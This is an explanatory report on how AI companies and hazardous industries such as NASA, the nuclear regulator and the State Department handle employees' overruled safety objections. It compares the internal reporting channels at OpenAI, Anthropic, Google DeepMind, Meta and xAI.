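# How AI developers handle internal safety dissent, and whether rivals adopt the dissenters' ideas

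## What is internal safety dissent, and why do staff voice it or stay silent?

Internal safety dissent is a staff member's objection that a company decision or practice creates an unacceptable risk of harm. Staff at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have objected to how briefly the company tested a model before release, to what a customer wanted to do with it and, recently, to building stronger models at all. As early as March 2024, workers at leading AI companies had significant worries about the safety of their work, according to a government-commissioned report described in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024).

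Safety dissent is narrower than disagreement. Two engineers who argue over which test better measures a model's hacking skill have a technical dispute, and both may be happy to launch however it is resolved. The dispute becomes safety dissent when one of them says that relying on the weaker test to approve the launch would expose people to a danger the company should not accept.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, often a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing". Much safety dissent may fall outside that wording, because an employee can consider a launch reckless even if it breaks no law. Leaking means passing confidential information to an outsider, usually a journalist, without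 permission. A leaker may be a dissenter, or may just have a grudge. The same person can object in a meeting, then call a reporter, and later write to a regulator.

### The path of one objection

Take an invented case. An evaluator, someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, notices ten days before a launch that her team ran its tests on an earlier version of the model. Training has continued since then, and she no longer knows how the model will respond to someone who wants help breaking into a computer network. She asks for a two-week delay to run the tests again. (Anonymous insiders made a similar complaint about OpenAI in April 2025, according to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns in the industry.)

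She goes first to the head of her safety team, who mainly wants to know whether she is right. If the head agrees, the request moves to an internal review group, which checks whether a model meets the company's own conditions for launch. The review group must also weigh the drawbacks of moving the date, which the safety team could ignore. If the product side refuses to move it, the chief executive decides, perhaps with a rival's release in mind. The board can replace the chief executive, but it may not meet until the two weeks are over. Any of these steps may be missing at a given company.

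Staff may also soften an objection as they pass it up to management. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several older studies in which subordinates played down bad news when they passed it to superiors. Executives can easily hear that "the team would like more time" when the team actually said "we don't know whether this is safe".

Her request can end in several ways:

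- Accepted: the launch moves by two weeks.
- Partly accepted: the model goes out on the original date, but only to a small group of customers while she repeats the tests.
- Overruled and dropped: the chief executive hears her out, launches anyway, and she goes back to work.
- Overruled and later revived: the company launches, something goes wrong or a new manager arrives, and testing the final version becomes a rule after all.
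- Carried elsewhere: she takes the idea to a regulator, a journalist, a rival or a company of her own.

An objection counts as "overruled" here only if someone with the authority to act heard it and decided against it. If the employee's team head tells her to let it go, or the review group never gets round to it, the objection has been dropped rather than overruled, and it has probably left no record. Being overruled also doesn't mean she was right. The second round of tests might have found nothing, and the chief executive might have had good reason to expect that.

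### Leaving, objecting and keeping quiet

The usual terms for her choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving, which gives voice time to work. Managers listen more to someone who could plausibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Sought-after AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere, which gives them leverage when they object but also tempts them to leave.

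Voice is a broad category, though. In work from the late 1990s, the communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing divided dissent by audience. Articulated dissent is addressed to someone who could change the decision, latent dissent to colleagues, and displaced dissent to family and friends, who can't change it. On Kassing's account, people choose an audience partly by guessing whether management will take the objection as constructive or hostile, and whether it will punish them. An evaluator who complains only to colleagues is dissenting, but the chief executive may never hear of it.

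A good deal of hidden dissent became visible in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee said in a staff group chat that the departing colleague had voiced "what we've all been saying".

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations make staff withhold information about possible problems. They treated this as a condition of the whole organisation, not as timidity in individuals. In their model, staff talk to each other about their experiences, watch how managers treat those who speak up, and come to a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless, or both. A newcomer can absorb that belief without ever being rebuffed. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, an account of the idea for general readers,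 lists lower motivation, withdrawal and staff turnover among the effects of silence. Staff who stay silent may therefore still leave, but later and with less explanation.

### Fear and futility

Staff may keep quiet because they think speaking up is dangerous or because they think it is useless, and these reasons need different remedies. A rule against retaliation might reassure an evaluator who expects to lose her job, but it wouldn't help one who expects managers to listen politely and then launch on the original date.

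Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees about their reasons for staying silent at work. The employees came from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other fields, and all were students in part-time MBA classes at one large urban university. In interviews lasting 25 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked for specific occasions when the person had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior, then sorted the answers into categories. Thirty-four of the 40 could name an occasion. Nine mentioned disagreements with company policies or decisions, and eight mentioned matters of ethics or fairness.

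Among the reasons for silence, twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", eleven feared damaging relationships they depended on, ten thought that speaking up would change nothing, and nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Many gave more than one reason. The ranking is weak evidence because each reason differs from the next by only one person, but it's clearer that much of the fear was social rather than official. Policies against retaliation don't stop a colleague from quietly leaving someone out of meetings. Milliken and colleagues suggest a speculative model in which a bad label makes colleagues less willing to cooperate, the person's work suffers, and the poor work seems to confirm the label.

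The interviews also fit the idea that silence is a collective habit. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that co-workers knew about the issue and felt just as unable to raise it. The interviewees were a small sample of business students more than twenty years ago, so the results are weak evidence of how common silence is at an AI company. They are better evidence of the kinds of reasons people have for staying silent.

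Some staff stay silent even though they have never had a bad experience of speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, on the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or out of place. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), lists five such beliefs: that the boss identifies with whatever an employee wants to criticise, that employees need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they must not go over the boss's head, that they must not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up has bad consequences. The belief about data is awkward for safety work, as with the invented evaluator, who wants two weeks because she doesn't have the data yet.

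Low standing probably makes staff more afraid to speak up and more likely to think it futile. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They found that people's feeling that they had little power was a key factor in their silence, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

These two worries don't always keep people silent, since people who speak up have them too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers 30 whistleblowers, over 90% of them insiders. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in between 40% and 80% of the cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously.

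### What software and AI staff have told researchers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to these staff until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money. Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review only after the model was trained, when any serious change meant a delay. Interviewees said that early advice was much better received.

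An intern at a company that depended on user engagement also described a demand for solid data, this time from the business. His team had to show that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he saw no evidence that strong during his time there. He also had three bosses in three months, and reorganisations like these broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

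Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy on paper but its practice or outcomes change little. Individual employees then have to push for change at their own risk. One interviewee said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a launch one day and saw nothing to protect him. Ali and colleagues found the risk especially damaging for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

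Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, looked beyond ethics teams, collecting 115 survey responses from software practitioners in 2022 about ethical concerns at work and interviewing 21 of the respondents. The outcome depended greatly on how much change an objection would require. When one practitioner reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly. Another warned that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A third, who worked in payday lending, thought objecting was pointless because he objected to the business itself. By this measure, a two-week delay is a fairly modest request, while a call to stop training stronger models is much closer to objecting to payday lending itself.

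Refusing was also easier for people with savings and harder for those with dependants. One interviewee pointed out that engineers on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. A few respondents found it harder to object to a boss they liked. Resignations had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, while in another case the client cancelled the project. Some people neither left nor objected but did deliberately poor work, which doesn't clearly fit Hirschman's categories of exit and voice.

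Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study doesn't measure how common such concerns are. Only one of their interviewees worked at a "Big Tech" company at the time. A broader 2024 survey by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo covered 421 developers, but they were developers in general, not staff of frontier AI companies (those working on the most capable models). According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms.

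No published survey seems to give a usable rate for how often staff at frontier AI companies voice safety concerns or stay silent. AIWI has been inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about barriers to speaking up, and plans to publish a report. Staff at these companies probably face some particular barriers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a launch or a rise in the company's value may reward all staff, so an objector threatens colleagues' money as well as the schedule. The paper also says that people with confidentiality agreements will probably worry that talking to outside reviewers would breach their contracts.

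The remaining evidence is journalism, which is suggestive but thin. In the Irish Times report, a dozen employees described discussions of AI risk in office channels, encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six of them said some workers were now urging top executives to pause. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, attributed the earlier silence to fear of seeming too alarmist. This is again a fear of being labelled, although Leahy is a campaigner describing other people's motives. Mint, citing an Axios report with more than two dozen sources, wrote that several workers doubted how seriously management takes safety, which sounds more like a belief that speaking up is futile.

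### The disputes nobody hears about

Nearly everything public about dissent at AI companies comes from disputes that leaked or ended with someone leaving, which can badly mislead. Suppose one company receives 100 safety objections in a year, accepts 70 and overrules 30, and two of the overruled objectors resign and talk to the press. A second company receives ten objections, overrules all ten, and also loses two people who talk to the press. Both companies would have the same public record of two resignations over overruled warnings, so outsiders couldn't tell which one usually accepts objections. A third company, where staff had given up objecting, would have no public record of dissent and might look the best of the three.

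The same filter affects collections of cases. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them in 2026, six with named individuals and sixteen anonymous. It drew them all from public sources and did not contact the companies. In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first and some change at the company followed. This doesn't show that speaking up always works, because a case with no visible effect is much less likely to become well known. OpenAI accounts for six of the sixteen anonymous cases and xAI for five, which might reflect more dangerous decisions, more staff willing to leak, or just more reporters covering those companies.

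Interviews reach some, but not all, of the people whom the news misses. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The staff with the most to lose by talking are probably the hardest for any study to reach. Milliken and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking ordinary employees about times they had said nothing, whether or not they had ever been in a dispute. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of a frontier AI company. Such a study would need to count all the objections staff raised, including those the company accepted, and estimate how many they kept to themselves.

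## What do other hazardous industries do with an overruled objection?

The record of overruled objections is much fuller in spaceflight than in AI, because investigators questioned people on both sides after astronauts died. The best-documented dispute took place on 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, wanted to wait for warmer weather.

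### The night before Challenger

Each booster came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, heard that afternoon that the launch site in Florida might get as cold as 18°F (−8°C). He called the engineers together, and they agreed that such cold was far outside their experience. By 8:45 that evening they were on a conference call with Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters.

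Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, explained that cold hardens the rubber O-rings and slows their sealing, so that it is like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had got past the first seal and turned the grease behind it jet black. Someone on the call pointed out that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but when people asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying to get the relevant data since October.

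Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and its booster manager, Joe Kilminster, backed him. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, one that might ground the shuttle until April.

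Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly went through his photographs again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, until both gave up. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke.

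Lund later said Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it, partly because the earlier cold joint had held. Boisjoly left feeling "badly defeated", although he accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and decide otherwise. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

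Thiokol's managers overruled the objection, and nobody told NASA's most senior launch officials about it. Shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they hadn't known. Thomas was sure he wouldn't have launched if he had.

### Bad communication or a bad habit?

The Presidential Commission blamed the way the decision was made. It concluded that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy had also waived a formal launch constraint on the joint six times in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. If the Commission's explanation is complete, the remedy is to make sure objections reach senior managers.

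The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers and managers had analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flown again, until damage that the design didn't allow for seemed ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers had taken part in it too. One of Boisjoly's charts that night came from an older presentation and gave the rationale for continuing to fly. A sudden limit of 53°F therefore looked inconsistent with what Thiokol had been telling NASA.

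Her account fits some awkward details in the testimony. Aldrich found that the booster project hadn't classed seal erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly-reporting system. Mulloy still maintained that the dispute was for his own level to resolve, since it broke no launch rule. The senior officials who said they would have stopped the launch may well have been right, but that was easy to say afterwards. The two explanations also overlap. In a separate chapter on the joint's history, the Presidential Commission described how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

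### What became of the engineers and the joint

Boisjoly gave the investigators documents that damaged his employer's case. He said that Thiokol then excluded him from the redesign and that colleagues shunned him. He went on leave with post-traumatic stress, never returned, and sued the company without success. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent years lecturing on engineering ethics.

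Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued against launching even after his company dropped its objection. Thiokol sidelined him after he testified, but members of Congress objected, and he later led the redesign. His team added a third O-ring, better insulation, heaters to keep the seals warm, and a metal lip to stop the joint from opening under pressure. Shuttles flew again in September 1988. Some of this work had begun before the accident. In the summer or autumn of 1985, while flights continued, Marshall had set out to buy new casings for joint tests. NASA adopted the engineers' idea in full, but only one of the two best-known objectors was still at Thiokol to work on it.

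### Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the request to the Defense Department after she found no official requirement behind it. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but didn't send it. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

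Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. The Board observed that engineers again had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the pictures that might have proved it. This supports Vaughan's argument, since the habit had persisted through seventeen years of better reporting lines.

On the Board's recommendation, NASA created a separate chain of command for technical judgement, with technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* show their authority coming down from the Administrator, who heads the agency, separately from the project managers' authority. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes up a level in both chains.

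Any team member at NASA can formally dispute a decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* list three choices for someone who has heard a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and ask for the dissent to be recorded and raised to the next level. According to a NASA presentation (2023), the agency has called this process formal dissent since 2020. The technical authorities guide the case, which can go as high as the Administrator, and the filer should face no retribution. Under NASA's project rules, the two sides write a joint statement of the agreed facts, their positions and their reasons. The rules call for a timely review but don't set a fixed number of days.

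NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* claims that numerous dissents have led to changes, but NASA's assessment of its own procedure isn't strong evidence. In one public case, the process worked even though the objectors lost. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because of foam on the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them openly and gave his reasons. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam did damage. The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't tell us whether the risk was worth taking.

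### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a more detailed procedure. Under its directive (NRC, 2023), any employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against a settled agency position, normally after trying to resolve the disagreement informally. (A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers positions still in draft.) A panel, usually of three specialists, then examines the case. The filer can nominate candidates for one seat, and the chair normally comes from outside the office that will decide the case.

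The panel is fairly independent, but its report isn't binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and must give written reasons. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors can't appeal.

The directive sets a target of 135 business days, about 27 weeks, for a decision and another 77 business days for an appeal. Officials can extend both periods, or act faster if the danger looks immediate. The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. Filers can ask to have it made public, but managers decide. The directive forbids retaliation by managers or colleagues, and tells managers to make sure performance reviews don't penalise anyone for filing. Someone who doesn't want to be named can file through a manager, but the programme doesn't accept fully anonymous filings.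 Whatever the outcome, the filer must carry out work based on the final decision.

Some filers do persuade the panel. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, describes two panels that upheld staff complaints. One found that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station, a reactor in Washington State, and the other found that it had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska without justification. Staff don't use these routes often. NRC charts show no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, in an agency of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people.

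Retaliation has been a recurring worry. The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the process in 2000, partly to find out whether it led to reprisals. The NRC produced a study of reprisal in 2018 and drew up changes in 2019 based on users' most common complaints. The repeated reviews suggest that staff stayed nervous about filing, but they don't establish that managers often punished those who did.

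It is easier to show that objections are decided slowly. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes how NRC staff filed an objection to letting the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run a reactor after one of its two emergency generators exploded in a test. The plant's licence allowed 10 days with one generator, and the owner obtained permission for up to 62. Under the 2023 targets, an ordinary decision on an objection could come months after a permission like that had expired.

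The NRC's critics in the nuclear industry also think the process is slow, but they worry more about the burden it puts on everyone else. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, argued that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". In March 2026 the agency revised the programme to spend much less time on each case, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). An official told Nuclear News that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Faster answers would help filers too, as long as the panel doesn't spend less time investigating.

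### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department, though not a hazardous industry in the same sense, has one of the oldest formal systems for dissent. It grew out of the Vietnam War. After a group of officials signed a protest, their superiors faced a demand to fire them all (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). They kept their jobs, and in February 1971 the department gave officers a right to dissent. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a staff body called the Open Forum objected that the first procedure didn't oblige anyone to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department created the Dissent Channel and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling the messages.

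The State Department's rules, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2016), opened its Dissent Channel to all the department's US citizen employees. The Policy Planning Staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to reply substantively, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). It normally passes the message to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), anyone who retaliates against a filer or reveals their identity to unauthorised people can be disciplined. The channel has no expert panel like the NRC's, and no comparable appeal.

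Few people used it early on. The American Foreign Service Association counts five messages in 1971 and 1972, while the writer Kai Bird, in an article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, counts four. Bird also describes Thomas Boyatt, who ran the Cyprus office and filed a dissent over Henry Kissinger's policy there in 1974. Boyatt lost that post within days. The reply came five months later and only confirmed that his message had arrived. He became an ambassador after Kissinger left office.

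Diplomats disagree about whether the State Department's Dissent Channel has changed the department. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2011) credited it with making senior officers more tolerant of argument. Another, in The Foreign Service Journal (2015), wrote that colleagues were suspicious of dissenters and that the channel was a last resort. In January 2017 about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary publicly told such officials to support the administration's programme or leave.

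*Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six US agencies by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found few public cases in which a channel led to change. It separates channels that only inform leaders from those that investigate and reach a conclusion. The State Department's channel mostly informs leaders, so a low success rate there is weak evidence of how well an NRC panel performs.

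### Can a company appoint its own dissenter?

An easier option is to assign someone at each meeting to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had an assigned devil's advocate with groups that had a member who really disagreed. In one experiment, the sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the assigned position. In another, the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

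These were short laboratory tasks with nobody's career at stake, and they measured how people thought, not whether an organisation avoided an accident. But they give managers a reason to protect a real dissenter like Boisjoly before hiring someone to play the role.

### Four features to look for

Whether an organisation runs rockets or trains AI models, an outsider can check four things about how it treats an objection.

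- **A written answer.** Someone with authority replies to the objection itself, with reasons, before the decision takes effect. An evaluator with ten days until a launch gets nothing from a reply due in 27 weeks.
- **An independent decider.** The person who rules on the objection shouldn't own the schedule or the decision under challenge. An independent panel helps, but only partly if the manager under challenge can set its report aside.
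- **A record.** The file should keep the objection in the objector's own terms. Thiokol's fax to NASA carried Kilminster's signature and a recommendation to launch, without mentioning that engineers still objected. Marshall's director saw it at 5 a.m. and took the matter as settled.
- **A right of appeal.** The objector can take the case to someone above the decider without asking the decider's permission. Mulloy did telephone Aldrich late on the night before Challenger flew, but he talked about rough seas where the ships would recover the boosters, and didn't mention the seals.

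## What formal routes do AI companies give an objector?

Most large companies have a procedure for reporting misconduct, which an employee could use if they thought a colleague had faked a test result. Procedures for contesting a technical judgement are rarer. The hypothetical evaluator needs one of these, because the team honestly tested an outdated version of a model and the launch decision needs another look. Among the leading AI companies, OpenAI has published the closest thing to such a procedure.

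### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, so staff don't have to show that anyone broke a law. The policy's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process, and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities.

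OpenAI wants staff to raise these concerns in ordinary meetings first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team. They can do so anonymously through the Integrity Line, which dates to April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* web page. Compliance can reply through the line without learning who the person is.

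From there, OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The person who reported it should normally get an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check on the person again 30 to 45 days later.

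For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the case. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises leadership on safeguards) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review isn't a formal investigation, and it lists the two-day and 30-day targets only under misconduct.

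If the chief executive never learned that the evaluator's team had tested an older version, Compliance could tell him, and the launch might be delayed. But if he knew and chose to launch anyway, Compliance could close the case because the right person had decided with enough information. The procedure is therefore better at getting a lost objection to the chief executive than at reopening one he has overruled. OpenAI is fairly open about this. It asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision followed sound reasoning and real debate, because if so "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is often true, but Thiokol's managers could have defended their decision to support the Challenger launch in the same way.

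An investigator examines an intentional breach of a safety policy because it counts as misconduct, but an accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework seems to get only the lighter review.

OpenAI's policy doesn't specify what the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee can do with a concern. Leadership can override the advisory group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove. The board committee has more formal power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But Compliance decides whether a concern reaches the committee, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no stated way for an employee to appeal to the committee directly.

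Some staff see these bodies as the place to take a grievance. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to both bodies in October 2026, just after OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety staff. Among other things, they asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including deliberately isolating someone, which is close to what many of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared. Its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager and an objector could easily disagree about whether a bad review is retaliation. AIWI warns that company promises like this one may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

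### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for possible harmful use, a forum for general concerns and suggested safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has published a detailed procedure for the anonymous channel, covering what to report, how the company investigates, confidentiality and retaliation.

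Anthropic wrote its reporting procedure for employees and board members, but according to AIWI, outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use it too. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the scaling policy. That role makes it awkward for the officer to judge complaints about how the company applied the policy. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 on whether an impartial person receives reports.

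The board is supposed to oversee the officer. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised a way to bring reports about the officer's own conduct to board members, and said the officer would tell the board about serious breaches. The Institute still gave Anthropic zero both for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for a right of appeal to an independent body or board committee.

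Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a less direct route for an objector. Anthropic set it up to replace ordinary shareholder control, and its main power is to choose a majority of the board. The trustees could eventually replace directors who ignored a serious warning, but that is little help to an evaluator who has ten days until a launch.

Anthropic's anonymous channel takes reports that the company may have broken its own safety rules, even if it broke no law. An evaluator who objects that the company tested only an earlier version of a model has a strong case if the scaling policy requires tests on the final version. If the policy permits tests on an earlier version, she has no breach to report, however dangerous she thinks the launch is. She could still raise her concern in the general forum, but Anthropic hasn't published a procedure for deciding disputes there.

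Another drawback of tying the channel to the scaling policy is that when the company drops a commitment, staff can no longer use the channel to report breaches of it. The Institute criticised version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, for retreating from Anthropic's commitments to pause.

The procedure also isn't a full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic told readers so, according to AIWI. The company handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published.

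### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Its staff are covered by Google's Code of Conduct, which gives employees and the extended workforce several ways to report a concern and forbids retaliation. Google described its arrangements more fully in a survey for the Future of Life Institute. The Institute gave Google good marks for including breaches of its safety framework and poor risk management, so staff can apparently report more than lawbreaking. It's much less clear who could act on a technical objection. The Institute couldn't tell which body inside the company, if any, can stop a launch without the executives' agreement.

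Meta's Code of Conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders can't obtain. In its survey answers, Meta said it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks. This would let staff report, anonymously if they wished, any breach of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A technical objection could qualify if the danger were serious enough, but Meta hasn't said how it would judge such an objection. The Chief AI Officer may well have approved the disputed decision.

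xAI has said only in general terms that employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This route goes outside the company and wouldn't suit a disagreement about whether a test was good enough. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal policy and, when asked why it kept the policy private, answered that it applied only to xAI employees (*Survey Responses*, 2025).

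The Institute mentions Microsoft, which isn't one of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes yearly figures. Those figures cover the whole company, and the Institute doesn't say whether they separate AI safety from matters like fraud or harassment. It also doesn't describe any Microsoft procedure for contesting a technical judgement about AI.

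In the table, "none found" means that the Institute gave no credit for a commitment after reading the public documents and any survey answers.

| Company | Who may use the route | Does it cover lawful risks? | Who decides | Answer and appeal | Usage figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, contractors and others providing services | Yes | Compliance with experts; it may refer the concern upward | Notice when a review ends; no appeal | None published |
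| Anthropic | Staff and board members; apparently some outside partners | Yes, if they breach the scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | No deadline found for a reply; no appeal found | None published |
| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce | Apparently yes | Not public | Little credit for replies; partial credit for appeals | None published |
| Meta | "Covered individuals"; AI procedure in development | Planned for catastrophic risks and framework breaches | Reports would go to the governance function and two executives | None found | None published |
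| xAI | Employees | Unclear | Not public | None found | None published |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Yearly, company-wide |

None of the AI companies publicly promises to answer a technical objection with a written decision that gives reasons, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for its staff. OpenAI comes closest, but it promises only to tell anonymous objectors when the review has ended, and it warns that the result may not satisfy them.

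### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, scores AI companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, with research support from AIWI. Some items are specific to AI, and the rest come from international standards such as ISO 37002 and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The Institute rates each item from 0 to 10 and gives zero where it finds no information. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

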